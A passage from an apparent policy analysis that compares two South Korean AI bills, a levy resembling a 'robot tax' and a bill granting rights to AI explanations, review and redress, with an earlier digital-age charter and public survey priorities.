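Article 16 of the charter also calls for a stronger safety net but does not specify who should pay for it. The levy resembles the "robot tax" that MSIT had listed among the disputes of the digital age in 2023. In the Gallup survey that winter, the robot tax ranked last of 20 issues in both public awareness and the perceived importance of resolving it. Lee Hae-min's proposal therefore reflects little of the priorities the public expressed when the charter was new.

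The second bill, proposed by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers on 2 September, deals with individual rights. Its sponsors want to supplement the AI Basic Act, which they see as centred on industry, technology and safety (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*). The bill would give everyone the right to use basic AI services, receive an explanation of an AI decision, have the decision reviewed and seek redress for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order those responsible to correct them.

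Neither 김 nor 이 mentions the charter in reporting on these bills. Cha's bill partly overlaps with the charter, notably on equal access and the protection of personal data, but it would also create a body with a duty to act on complaints. The charter's drafters had left that to later legislation. Lawmakers proposed it three years after the drafters finished, under another president's slogan.
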